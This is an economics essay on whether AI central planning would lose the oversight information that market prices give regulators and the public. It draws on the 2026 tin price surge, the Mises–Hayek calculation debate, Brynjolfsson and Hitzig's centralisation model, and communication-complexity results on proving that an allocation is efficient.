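# Would AI economic planning lose the oversight information that prices provide?

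## What prices tell people who do not run the economy

In a market economy, many separate purchases at market prices determine how much of the world's tin goes into food cans and how much into circuit boards. A market price is the rate at which people who own goods, and can refuse a deal, exchange them. Under central planning, one authority decides how to divide the tin. Economists have disputed since 1920 whether such an authority could manage without market prices, and AI has revived the dispute because a capable enough system might succeed where human planners failed. But people also use prices to check on an economy they do not run. When they see a price jump or a shop empty out, they ask what has gone wrong. An AI system might allocate tin well but leave people with no way to tell if it stopped doing so.

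In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) uses tin to explain how prices coordinate people. He supposes that somewhere in the world a new use for tin has appeared, or a source of supply has been lost. If a source is lost, the buyers who relied on it bid against other suppliers' customers, and the price rises. A can maker on another continent sees the higher price and uses less tin. She does not know whether a mine closed or someone invented a new product, and Hayek thought it very significant that she does not need to know.

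The effect then spreads to other materials. *Tin* (Friedline, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey, lists aluminium, glass, paper, plastic and tin-free steel as substitutes in cans, and epoxy resins as a substitute for solder. If enough can makers turn to aluminium, its price rises too, and a window-frame maker who has never bought tin starts to economise on aluminium. Hayek compared producers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He was impressed that tens of thousands of people would move in the right direction when perhaps a handful knew the cause, though he did not think they would adjust perfectly.

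Something similar happened in January 2026, when tin prices reached a record high. Makers of solder and electronics kept their stocks low and bought only what they had to, according to SMM's *SHFE Tin Fluctuates at Highs After Hitting New Record* (2026), a bulletin from a firm that reports Chinese metal prices.

### The same price, seen from outside

The record price also drew attention from people who were not buying tin. Friedline estimated that tin averaged 1,500 cents a pound in London over 2025, or about $33,000 a ton. By mid-January it was closing above $53,000. The International Tin Association, an industry body, looked for a cause and found that the supply troubles in Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of Congo had hardly changed in three months, while investors had become much more active, especially in China. It concluded that supply and demand were not the main driver. A Chinese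 industry association had already called the rally "unreasonable" in December.

The Mining Weekly article *Speculators push illiquid tin to records, ignoring fundamentals* compared tin's 55% price rise over three months with the amount of tin in exchange warehouses. London stocks had more than doubled since early December, to 7,060 tons, and Shanghai stocks had grown by 40% since early January. If users had been running short of tin, those stocks should have been shrinking.

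The Shanghai Futures Exchange had already limited the positions traders could hold when that comparison appeared. Tin fell 3% in London on 26 January, according to Business Recorder's *Copper climbs, tin under pressure from China position limits* (2026), but was rising again by the middle of that week.

Later prices do not settle whether the sceptics were right. Miningmx's *Tin price defies supply reality on scarcity narrative*, which relays a Reuters analysis, reports that tin still cost $55,225 a ton around the middle of the year, not far below January's peak of $59,040, although forecasters expected mine output to grow by 8.7% over the year and consumption to fall slightly. It also attributes the high price to speculators. In September, *AI boom turns copper, aluminum and niche metals into 'compute metals'* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, instead attributed the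 rise to demand from AI servers and data centres. By 5 November tin had dropped to $45,985, 22% below the peak and its lowest price since 7 April, according to a Chinese market bulletin, 每日经济新闻's *伦敦金属交易所（LME）三个月期锡跌至45985美元/吨，创4月7日以来最低水平* (2026). The fall fits the Tin Association's warning that prices could drop sharply once investors sold, but growing mine output would also have lowered the price.

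So the price gave outsiders a reason to investigate, but they needed warehouse counts, trading data and news from the mines to learn more. Hayek's can maker benefits from not having to learn why the price changed, but a regulator who wants to know whether tin is going to the wrong place needs that explanation.

Some errors never show up in prices. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), which describes a benchmark for comparing markets with computed plans, notes that prices do not automatically reflect rights, distribution, public goods or environmental costs. For example, a mine that poisons a river can sell its tin at the same price as a mine that does not.

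### Deciding, checking and correcting

An AI allocator is an AI system that decides which people or organisations get which resources. It might ration beds in one hospital or run a whole economy. Running a whole economy is central planning, which Hayek defined as "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan", as distinct from competition, which he described as planning by many separate people. An overseer is any person or body outside the allocator that tries to detect and correct its errors, such as a consumer, an auditor, a regulator or a voter. Oversight information is information that lets an overseer detect that an allocation is wrong.

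Information that helps an allocator decide may not help an overseer. An allocator with a live count of every tin ingot and a good forecast of every factory's needs could allocate very well and publish none of this information. Conversely, a photograph of ingots piled up behind a closed factory would add nothing to what this allocator knows, but it could be the first evidence anyone else has seen of a mistake.

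Being able to correct an error is another separate matter. In the tin episode, the Tin Association could only study the market and publish its opinion. The Shanghai exchange could change the trading rules, but this held the price down for only a day or two.

*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012), a review of research on financial markets, describes how regulators, lenders, employees and customers learn from prices they do not set. It distinguishes two kinds of price efficiency. "Forecasting price efficiency" is how well a security's price predicts its later value. "Revelatory price efficiency" is how far the price reveals the information a decision-maker needs to act well.

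A share price can be an accurate forecast without helping managers decide whether to invest. The review takes its example from a 1997 model by James Dow and Gary Gorton, in which everyone expects a firm to pass up a new project. Speculators then have no reason to find out whether the project is any good. The share price correctly reflects that the firm will not invest, but the managers cannot learn from it whether they are making a mistake.

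Prices are also harder to interpret when traders expect an overseer to step in. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) models a board of directors that uses the share price to decide whether to replace a chief executive. In the model, the price equals the firm's value if the board does nothing, plus the gain from intervention multiplied by the chance that the board intervenes. Suppose the board wants to replace the chief executive of any firm worth less than 70, and a replacement adds 20. A badly run firm worth 60 will trade at 80 if traders are sure the board will act, the same price as a tolerably run firm worth 80 that the board would leave alone. The board cannot tell from the price alone which of the two firms it has.

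The board can avoid this problem if it already knows roughly what the firm is worth. If its own estimate is always within 10 of the true value, it can tell 60 from 80, and the price gives it the exact figure. In the full model, an overseer with precise information of its own learns what it needs from the market. One with moderately precise information may step in too often or too rarely, and one with poor information cannot learn from the price. This holds even though the model assumes that the market knows the firm's condition perfectly. An overseer who relied on a single published number to judge an AI allocator could likewise know too little to learn from it.

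### Three arrangements

How much oversight information people would lose depends on what the AI systems do. They might only trade in markets. A solder maker's purchasing system would bid for tin against a can maker's, each spending its owner's money, and either owner could refuse the deal. The bidding would still produce a market price, which journalists could compare with warehouse stocks, as they did in January 2026.

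Or an AI system might set prices and let people choose how much to buy. These would be accounting prices, meaning prices set by a planning body rather than reached through exchange. An accounting price for tin shows what the allocator estimates tin is worth, but it is not evidence that the estimate is right. To check the estimate, an overseer has to see whether buyers queue for tin or leave it unsold. The Polish economist Oskar Lange wanted a planning board to correct its prices by watching for such shortages and surpluses.

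Under direct assignment, the AI system sends each factory a set quantity of materials, and nobody buys anything. The system could still use something like prices. Hayek argued that even a single mind with all the facts would have to attach a numerical value to each scarce resource, because it could not rework the entire plan for every small change. But those values would be internal to the allocator, and would not reflect anyone else's decisions to buy or refuse. Overseers would have requests, complaints and physical counts, along with whatever the allocator disclosed.

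Real systems could combine direct allocation with auctions. An allocator might assign tin directly to hospitals and defence plants and auction the rest. The auction price would then give some information about the tin withheld from sale.

### Four questions to ask of a signal

Prices are one signal among many, and the same questions apply to any of them:

1. Who produces it?
2. Can the allocator alter it?
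3. Who can see it?
4. Can those who see it act on it?

When a shop's sales fall, its customers produce the signal by spending their money elsewhere or keeping it. The manager, who is the allocator here, can cut prices or falsify the accounts, but he cannot make people buy, and the shortfall eventually shows in the bank balance. The owner and the lender see the figures, and anyone who walks past can see the empty aisles. The customers have already acted by leaving, which social scientists call "exit", as opposed to complaining, which they call "voice". The owner can dismiss the manager, and the lender can refuse the next loan.

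A shop's sales are a good signal with some large gaps. A drop in sales does not show whether the shop is badly run or the street outside is closed for repairs. People too poor to shop there do not affect its sales. And if the town has only one shop, customers may keep buying from it however bad it gets.

A planner might report that it met 98% of requests for tin this year. The planner produces this figure itself and can raise it without lying, for instance by rejecting doubtful requests before they are counted, or by counting a delivery of the wrong grade as a request met. The figure also rises when factories whose requests would have gone unmet give up asking. The planner chooses who receives the report, and a reader who doubts it needs another source to compare it with, as well as authority over the planner. None of this means that the report is false, since a planner doing superb work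 might publish the same 98%, but readers could not tell from the figure alone which kind of planner they had.

Market prices do not automatically pass the second question either. The tin market is small, and in January 2026 funds and speculators moved the price a long way. An AI allocator that traded on a large scale could do the same, and so change the prices people were using to judge it.

### The calculation debate

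Most of what economists have written about doing without market prices belongs to the socialist calculation debate. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes this as a dispute over whether a centrally planned economy could allocate resources rationally without such prices. The debate began in Vienna after the First World War. Otto Neurath, who ran an office for central economic planning in Munich in 1918 and 1919, proposed an economy "in kind", which would plan in physical quantities and do without money. Ludwig von Mises responded with an article in 1920 and a book in 1922. The article reached English readers in 1935, in a collection that Hayek edited. Lange and Abba Lerner replied to Mises in the 1930s with a form of socialism that kept prices, and Hayek wrote his 1945 essay, which contains the tin example, in response to Lange. In *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, Boettke, Candela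 and Truitt (2024) tell this history from Mises's side and continue it to the present. The newer participants include Paul Cockshott (1990) and King and Petty (2021), who hold that advances in computing have removed the old obstacle to planning.

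## Whether a planner could know enough, and what AI changes

Mises and Hayek gave several separate arguments that a central planner could not know enough to allocate resources well, and AI weakens some of them much more than others. A faster computer helps a planner who has the facts but cannot process them, though not one whose informants lie or who needs a fact that nobody has discovered yet. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that the dispute has reopened because neither man conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle.

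### Adding up costs without prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) granted that planners might know exactly which consumer goods people needed most. He also assumed that people under socialism could swap their rations, so that a cigar might trade for five cigarettes, and he expected planners to take notice when such rates changed. His objection was about production goods, meaning the machines, ore and half-finished parts used to make other things. If the state owns all of these, nobody exchanges them, so they have no market prices.

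His example is a new railway. The line would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use up iron, coal, machinery and labour. The planners can count the tons and the hours, but to tell whether the savings exceed the costs, they need a common unit for adding them up. Market prices provide one, because the price of iron depends on what its other users would pay for it.

Some socialists proposed calculating in hours of labour. Mises answered with an example in which a raw material takes an hour per unit to obtain. Product P takes two units of the material and eight hours of further work, while product Q takes one unit and nine hours. Both take ten hours in total, but P uses twice as much of the material. If the material is scarce, planners who count only hours have no reason to save it.

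Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) answer part of this objection in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*. They point out that a computer program can start from a long list of technically possible production methods and find an efficient combination of them. The same calculation can also produce a cost for each scarce resource, including raw materials. Planners therefore do not need a market just to get a common unit, but they do need a good list of methods and correct figures for each one. Much of the present dispute is about where those would come from.

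Mises also saw that prices let people check a decision after they have made it. A producer who cannot make a profit at market prices learns that other people have better uses for his materials. Without market prices, Mises wrote, the success of an economic change could be "neither appraised in advance nor later retrospectively determined". The planners would see how much finished cloth the mills produced but could rarely tell what it had cost. Mises was thinking of the planners' own ability to notice waste, but outside overseers would be even worse off if they had to take the planners' cost figures on trust.

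### Facts that many people hold

Hayek's argument begins with dispersed knowledge, meaning facts about needs, costs and opportunities that many people hold between them but no one holds in full. He accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with facts such as a machine standing idle, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, or a half-empty cargo ship that a shipper can fill at the last moment.

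The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that computers can now collect many facts of this kind. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was writing each store's restocking orders. A distant executive with detailed sales data may now know more about local demand for peppermint ice cream than the shopkeeper does. Hayek also complained that a central authority must work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality, but a database can keep a separate entry for every pallet.

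It is harder to find out how badly somebody needs the pallet. A factory manager who expects rationing has a reason to ask for more than the factory can use, and a sensor on the factory floor will not show whether the manager could have made do with less. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, argues that a planner must carry out the computation and obtain truthful reports, and that better algorithms help only with the computation. Large firms already have this trouble. The economist Craig Pirrong notes in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* that employees know a lot that their employers do not, and that firms use accounting systems and pay schemes to get at that knowledge. He asks why this would be easy for an AI system when it is hard for firms.

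### Skills that people cannot put into words

Some knowledge would not reach the planner even if everybody were honest, because people use it but cannot fully put it into words (tacit knowledge). In a 1968 lecture (translated as Hayek 2002), Hayek said that people could not list many of their useful skills or report them to a government agency. Much of what he meant was the ability to notice things, which people use only when prices show them that it is worth looking.

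The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that no amount of theory about the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. Self-driving cars have since learned this skill from examples, without anybody writing it down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI systems to learn much workplace knowledge the same way, from recordings of what skilled people do. They add that AI finds patterns no human could list, for instance in protein structures or fraudulent payments, so some useful knowledge now starts out in the machine.

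Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* accepts the point about driving but denies that it carries over to business. Its example is a bank manager who meets a borrower and senses that something is wrong. She draws on his posture, the rhythm of his speech, their earlier meetings and her knowledge of the town, but she could not list all these cues. An engineer training a model on such meetings would have to choose what to record. If he kept the transcript and the outcome of the loan but left out the handshake, the model could not learn from the handshake.

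That limit is real, but engineers can reduce it by recording more. The manager also notices only some things. A bank could compare defaults to see whether a model would judge borrowers better than she does, but the essay gives no such comparison.

Overseers gain little when a skill passes from a person to a model in this way, because the manager's tacit knowledge is now in the model's parameters, where nobody can put it into words either. When many banks each employ their own managers, a borrower whom one bank refuses can try another, and if he repays, the first bank has evidence of its mistake. If a single AI allocator refuses him, he has no other lender to try, so there is no such evidence.

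### Keeping up with change

Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change. If planners could make detailed plans years ahead and keep to them, their task would be far easier. He argued that national totals look stable only because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in for another that fails to deliver. Even a large mechanised plant needs to be able to buy roof tiles and stationery at short notice. Mises agreed that an economy in which nothing changed could do without economic calculation, at least if it began from the final state of a market economy.

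A planner has to process all this change as well as hear about it. Mises thought a father could manage a household, but that one mind was too weak to weigh up the countless production goods of a modern economy. In a foreword to Mises's article, the economist Yuri Maltsev recalls a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that even computers would need 30,000 years to finish a detailed and consistent plan for the following year.

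Computers have since become much more powerful. Dapprich and Greenwood report that in 2019 Paul Cockshott, extrapolating from small test economies, projected that a supercomputer could calculate a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. Dapprich's own model calculates only totals for whole sectors, and adding instructions for each firm would make the calculation much larger. Ova also points to nonconvex problems, which arise when choices are all-or-nothing. For example, half a steelworks is useless, so a planner must build a whole one or none. Each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possible plans. Computers can often find good answers to such problems without being able to prove that they are the best, but investors in a market choose among the same all-or-nothing projects and have no such proof either.

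Electricity grids show that software can keep up with rapid change in at least one industry. Pirrong describes how American grid operators collect offers from generators and bids from buyers, feed them into an optimisation program, and schedule output by location for intervals as short as five minutes. The operators get their figures from firms that own power stations and have money at stake. A planner copying this system for the whole economy would have to explain where comparable figures would come from once firms no longer owned the power stations.

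### Facts that appear only when people trade

AI has the least effect on the argument about knowledge that does not exist yet. Mises considered letting state enterprises charge each other for supplies, but argued that when a "coal syndicate" supplies an "iron syndicate", no price can form unless both own their means of production. Lange disagreed and thought a planning board could find usable prices by trial and error.

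In his 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He thought competition had to establish which things were goods at all and how scarce they were, whereas textbooks took the quantity of scarce goods as given. He conceded that people could produce more than a market does if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire could go into one computer, but he knew of no way to achieve that. He also accepted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers unknown facts, since the measurement would require already knowing them, so he relied on the broad historical record of societies that used competition. An overseer of a market economy therefore cannot see the inventions it has missed either.

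Cosmos Institute illustrates discovery with the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and the rest of the company objected, but its co-founder Akio Morita went ahead. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a commentary from a Dutch pension investor, makes the same point about the iPhone, which consumers were not asking for in 2006. These are good examples of surveys failing, but weaker evidence that only a market could have produced the idea, because Morita overruled his own company much as a planner might. The market contributed afterwards, when customers were free to refuse the Walkman and Sony would have borne the loss. Both products are also successes chosen with hindsight.

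Robert Murphy extended the argument in 2006, claiming that a planner would have to consider infinitely many possible products, including holidays on Mars. According to Dapprich and Greenwood, Cockshott and two colleagues replied that a market cannot do this either, because it has a finite number of entrepreneurs, each of whom can think of only so many ideas.

An AI allocator could run its own experiments. APG asks who would choose which ideas to test and when to give up on one. In a market, many investors make these choices separately, and an inventor rejected by one can ask another. A planner could imitate this by giving several teams separate budgets and letting each back its own projects. But the teams would be spending public money, and the allocator would still set each budget.

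### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put two of these arguments, about tacit knowledge and processing power, into a mathematical model. The model describes a firm, though they apply its lessons to whole economies. Two local managers each work with an asset, such as a café, and a headquarters may own both assets or neither. The three parties first agree who will own what. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce something together and divide the proceeds.

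Headquarters and the two managers divide the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. The managers can cooperate only through headquarters, so in the half of the orders where a manager joins before headquarters, she adds only what she could produce alone. In one order out of six she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining third she joins last and completes the group. Ownership matters because a manager who owns her café can earn something without headquarters, which gives her a reason to put in more effort.

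The answer then depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1.5, the same effort yields 50% more. Local autonomy, α, is the share (from 0 to 1) of the return on her effort that a manager could get with her café but without headquarters.

Take the return on a little more effort by a manager working with headquarters and one café, and call it 1. If headquarters owns both cafés, her share of the extra return is λ/6, plus a term for the full group. If she owns her own café, it is 1/6 + α/2, plus the same full-group term. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to work when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to:

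λ > 1 + 3α

The joint surplus is higher under central ownership whenever this condition holds (Proposition 1). With α at 0.2, the condition requires a coordination gain above 1.6. Central ownership can also be better somewhat below that threshold, because headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the assets.

Proposition 2 brings in Hayek's objection. Suppose a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and she cannot pass this knowledge on. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager works with it, the second café produces nothing, so headquarters and the manager have no coordination gain to share. The manager also can't earn anything alone, because she doesn't own her café. Headquarters ownership therefore weakens the managers' incentives and leaves headquarters' own incentives unchanged, so the joint surplus is higher when managers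 own their cafés. If an AI system can record what a manager knows and copy it to headquarters, this obstacle disappears and Proposition 1 applies again.

Proposition 3 allows for limited processing power. There are now N managers who are all alike, and headquarters can handle only K of their assets. It obtains the coordination gain on those K, whereas all N managers lose the ability to earn alone. With N managers, the weight on working in a pair with headquarters becomes (N−1)/(2(N+1)), and the weight on working alone stays at one half. Adding up the incentives of all the managers gives this sufficient condition for central ownership:

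λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

Suppose there are ten managers and α is 0.2, so the expression in brackets is about 1.24. If headquarters can handle only one asset, λ must exceed 12.4, and central ownership looks hopeless. The threshold falls to about 2.49 if headquarters can handle five assets and to about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. More computing power would not lower it further, so central ownership must still bring a real coordination gain to make up for what the managers lose. A chain of cafés that have little to do with one another might never gain that much.

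These numbers depend partly on the model's assumption that the gain λ is the same whichever assets headquarters combines and however many there are. The authors acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. In practice, coordinating a mine with its railway could be worth far more than coordinating two cafés.

### Reasons the centre might not win

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can, to centralise many more decisions. They also describe several forces against this. One is that some knowledge may be hard to record. Their 2025 examples include reading small facial cues, rare cases with little data, and unusual personal tastes. They expect these human advantages to shrink as AI improves.

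A more lasting obstacle is that signals cannot travel faster than light, which is why trading systems sit close to exchanges and Mars rovers have to act on their own. AI agents also could not write contracts covering every event, and might need the authority to deal with surprises on the spot. However, the paper also cites studies in which a single strong AI agent did better than a team of them.

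Laws and preferences could keep decisions local even where central control would be more efficient. Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can prevent a firm from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also prefer to have a human judge pass sentence.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said that the manager's job was to execute the plan, "not to plan". Across American retailing, the sales share of the four largest firms rose from below 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger.

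All of these firms centralised while operating in a market. Mrs. Fields had to buy its flour, and passers-by could refuse its cookies, so a bad plan would have shown up as a loss. Mises made the same point in 1920 about nationalised firms, which he said could calculate only because a market economy surrounded them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop. The shop failed to make a profit. People could judge the model by this result because the shop's customers were free not to buy.

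The retail record therefore supports the claim that computers help a centre decide, but it does not show that outsiders could still judge those decisions if the centre replaced the surrounding markets.

### A headquarters without an overseer

The model cannot settle that question because it includes no outside overseer, such as customers, regulators or voters. It compares arrangements by their joint surplus, which is the value that headquarters and the managers produce together, minus the cost of their efforts. It also does not allow headquarters to misuse an asset, because headquarters obtains the coordination gain when it owns an asset and can process it.

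Local autonomy matters in the model only because it encourages effort, but in a real firm it could also expose mistakes. A café manager who leaves the chain, ignores its menu and doubles her sales gives everyone evidence that headquarters was wrong. She cannot do this if headquarters owns every café. Central ownership might therefore meet the condition in Proposition 3 and raise the joint surplus while leaving overseers with less information than before, because the formula does not include that loss.

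Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss accountability, but outside their formal model. They warn that large firms could gain political influence through lobbying and through control of the information people see, and that people might invest less in education if AI reduced the rewards. They write that whether centralisation is politically harmful will depend less on centralisation itself than on how people hold power to account.

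### Computing and calculating

Martin Sandbu, a Financial Times commentator, brought the case for AI planning to a wide audience in August 2026. *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), published by INDEP, a network of researchers on democratic planning, quotes his main claim. Sandbu wrote that AI could make possible the planned economy that twentieth-century socialists dreamt of but never had a realistic chance of building, rather than the more intense capitalism most people expect. He argues that AI could extract information from prices in vast numbers of transactions. In a passage that Pirrong quotes, he goes further and suggests that AI might not need price information at all, because it could predict who wants or can produce what, and at what cost, better than prices could summarise it. He cites algorithms that already predict people's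 behaviour.

Pirrong's scornful reply raises some specific objections. A system might predict which car he will buy from his income and past purchases, but he doubts it could tell how much he values an extra hour of leisure, which may change from day to day. In production, machines break and workers find better ways to use them, often without being able to explain what they have learned. He says AI cannot keep up because it is bound by the data it was trained on. That is too strong, since AI systems can look up current records without retraining. But even current records of what people have done may not show what they would give up for more time off.

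Others reject the idea that planning is a computing problem. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that advances in computation cannot replace the discovery that happens through market competition. They were responding to people such as Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who had predicted that big data would make a planned economy achievable. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes them as saying that such proposals put "old wine into an irrelevant new bottle". They think Lange made the same mistake in the 1930s.

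Lynne Kiesling, an economist who studies electricity markets, distinguishes computation from economic calculation in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. Computation processes data, while economic calculation uses relative prices to judge what people give up when they put a resource to one use instead of another. She argues that data are an incomplete stand-in for knowledge because people produce them by perceiving, interpreting and acting. She quotes Stephen Phelan's remark that a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because it does not care which outcome occurs. People have to tell it that winning a chess game matters, or that it must not hit a pedestrian.

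Kiesling concludes that AI cannot perform economic calculation without human input. Many advocates of planning could accept that, since they want people to set the goals. The two sides disagree about what kind of input would be enough. Kiesling and Boettke want people to keep trading property and bearing profits and losses. Dapprich and Greenwood think a planner could learn a great deal from other kinds of choice, though they admit that their proposals leave open how local managers would be motivated to innovate. Boettke and Candela say that without profit and loss, planners could not tell which possible projects are worth doing. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that their program does this. They are right about the projects on its list, but Boettke and Candela are also concerned with projects that nobody has thought to list.

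### If the markets closed

Pirrong adds an objection that is specific to AI. Sandbu's planner would learn from market transactions, but those transactions will never occur if AI makes the allocation decisions. Cosmos Institute argues more broadly that people form their preferences and plans partly through buying and selling, so the plan would destroy the system the planner is trying to model.

Mises had anticipated this. He expected memories of the market economy to guide socialist planners for a time. But he thought the move to socialism would even out incomes and change what people bought, so the old prices would stop being a useful guide. An AI allocator trained on a century of market records would start with far better information about the old economy, but that information would also go out of date.

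The objection is right that market prices would be lost for anything the AI allocator assigns directly. The allocator would still have other data, such as stock counts, machine readings and hospital admissions. These records show what exists and what people did with it, but under rationing they reveal little about what people wanted. If every household receives two loaves of bread a day, the records will show that each took two, even if some wanted more or fewer.

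Planners could ask people about the rest. A survey can reveal wants that no purchase has recorded, including those of people too poor to buy anything. But respondents lose nothing by exaggerating, and Sony's surveys show how badly people can predict their interest in a product they have never used. Machine learning can forecast demand from past consumption, as Dapprich and Greenwood propose, though they do not expect the forecasts to be perfect.

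Experiments answer some of these difficulties. An allocator could offer randomly chosen workers a choice between a larger flat and a shorter working week. Their choices would be evidence of how much they value leisure, a preference Pirrong thought a planner could not learn. The allocator could also send extra steel to randomly chosen factories and measure how much more they produced, without relying on what managers said they needed. Nobody would have to own the steel for this to work. Dapprich would also let people spend tokens on consumer goods, so the allocator would keep getting evidence about those choices.

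So a planner would lose evidence of what owners of production goods will pay or accept when the gain or loss is their own, but it would still have other sources of data. Experiments can replace some of the lost evidence, but they are hard to run on a new industry or on a change that affects everybody at once. Nobody has run a modern economy on observation, surveys and experiments alone, so we don't know how much worse it would do.

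Even if experiments give the allocator all the information it needs, overseers face a further difficulty, because the allocator would choose which experiments to run and who saw the results. In a market, an entrepreneur who thinks existing firms have misjudged their customers can open a shop without those firms' permission. An overseer who suspected that the allocator had made a mistake would need the authority to order an experiment and the materials, such as steel, to run it.

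### Power as well as knowledge

Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, makes a separate case for decentralisation that would apply even to a planner who knew everything. He doubts that AI could match all the data collection and computation of a market, but even if it could, he would worry about the concentration of power. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In Acemoglu's view, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine was not caused by a failure to calculate the right allocation.

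An AI allocator with better information would have made that policy easier to carry out. To stop it, people outside the government would have needed to know that grain was leaving starving villages and to have the power to intervene.

Acemoglu does not assume that markets will keep power dispersed either. In 2023 he pointed to Google and Microsoft as companies whose business was to centralise information, and he imagined a large share of humanity getting its information from the same AI model. Hayek's admirers have long used his essay to argue against regulation, but Acemoglu thinks governments may now have to regulate AI companies to preserve the decentralisation Hayek wanted.

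## Prices as proof that an allocation is efficient

To use whatever power they have over an AI allocator, people need to tell a good allocation from a bad one. This is a different task from finding a good allocation, just as a hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but anybody can check a finished one in a minute. An allocation is harder to check than a sudoku because the relevant facts are spread among many people. A list of the factories that received tin does not show whether some other factory needed it more.

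Economists have worked on this checking problem for about fifty years, and they have found that prices can serve as the proof.

### How little a market has to communicate

The economist Leonid Hurwicz developed a way to measure how much information people must exchange to establish that an allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (Albrecht, 2023) illustrates the idea with three buyers, who would pay up to $3, $2 and $1 for one unit of a good, and three sellers, who could supply a unit at a cost of $0, $1 and $2. An oracle who knows all six figures announces a price of $1.50 and tells the $3 and $2 buyers to buy, the $0 and $1 sellers to sell, and the other two to stay out. Each person compares the price with their own figure and agrees. An outsider who knows none of the figures can then be sure that the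 oracle chose correctly, because anyone with a better option at $1.50 would have objected.

Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter (1974), proved that in a convex economy no method can verify that an allocation is efficient using fewer numbers than competitive prices require. James Jordan proved in 1982 that the competitive market is the only method that reaches this minimum while leaving nobody worse off than if they had stayed out. The proofs require messages to change smoothly as people's circumstances change, because otherwise a method could lower its count by packing several numbers into one, as when 12 and 34 become 1324.

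"Convex" means roughly that goods can be divided into any amount, and that a person who likes two baskets equally would like a mixture of them at least as much. This assumption fails for someone who would be equally happy with a violin or a cello, since half of each is useless. It also fails for all-or-nothing projects such as a steelworks, and for any industry in which doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

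Albrecht concludes that AI cannot change the comparison, because a planner trying to minimize the information it needs could do no better than copy the market. That follows if the planner has to learn everything from what people tell it. The proofs do not cover a planner that gets information without anyone sending a message, for example by reading stock levels from sensors or predicting demand from old records.

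### One item and two people

Suppose A values an item at 7 and B values it at 4, and each knows only their own value. An outsider wants proof that A should have the item. If A says "7" and B then says "let A have it", the outsider knows that A's value is 7 and B's is at most 7. Neither has mentioned a price, but the outsider can now tell that at a price of 7, A would be willing to keep the item and B would be willing to go without it.

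They could also reveal less. A might say only that the item is worth at least 6 to him, and B that it is worth at most 5 to her. Any price from 5 to 6 then works. If A instead says "at least 3" and B says "at most 5", both statements are true and A is still the right person, but the outsider has no proof, because A's value might be 3 and B's might be 5.

So the messages prove that A should have the item only if the lowest value they leave open for A is at least as high as the highest value they leave open for B. Any number from B's highest to A's lowest is a price both can accept, and it must lie between their true values, 4 for B and 7 for A. People who prove who should have the item therefore also determine a price, even if they never discuss money.

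Checking the result takes little information. If someone announces that A gets the item at 5.5, A only has to check whether it is worth at least 5.5 to him, and B whether it is worth more than 5.5 to her. Neither needs to know the other's value, and the outsider only needs to know that both agreed.

### Nisan and Segal's theorem

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that the same result holds for any number of people and any list of possible allocations, including allocations of indivisible goods. In their setting, each person privately attaches a value to every allocation, and the efficient allocation is the one with the highest total value. Adding the values makes sense because they assume that people can compensate one another with money.

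An oracle again proposes an allocation and makes a public announcement, which each person accepts or rejects using only their own values. If everyone accepts, the outsider must be able to conclude that the allocation is efficient. Real conversations also fit this description, because someone could read the transcript back and each participant could confirm that they would have sent the messages under their name.

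Prices in this setting can be very general. Each person gets a personal price list, with a price for every possible allocation. Write u(i,k) for the value that person i places on allocation k, and p(i,k) for that person's price. A price equilibrium is an allocation k, together with price lists, that meets two conditions for every alternative k′:

- Choice condition: u(i,k) − p(i,k) ≥ u(i,k′) − p(i,k′) for every person i. At these prices, nobody would rather have another allocation.
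- Revenue condition: the sum of p(i,k) over all people is at least the sum of p(i,k′). At these prices, a seller could not collect more by choosing another allocation.

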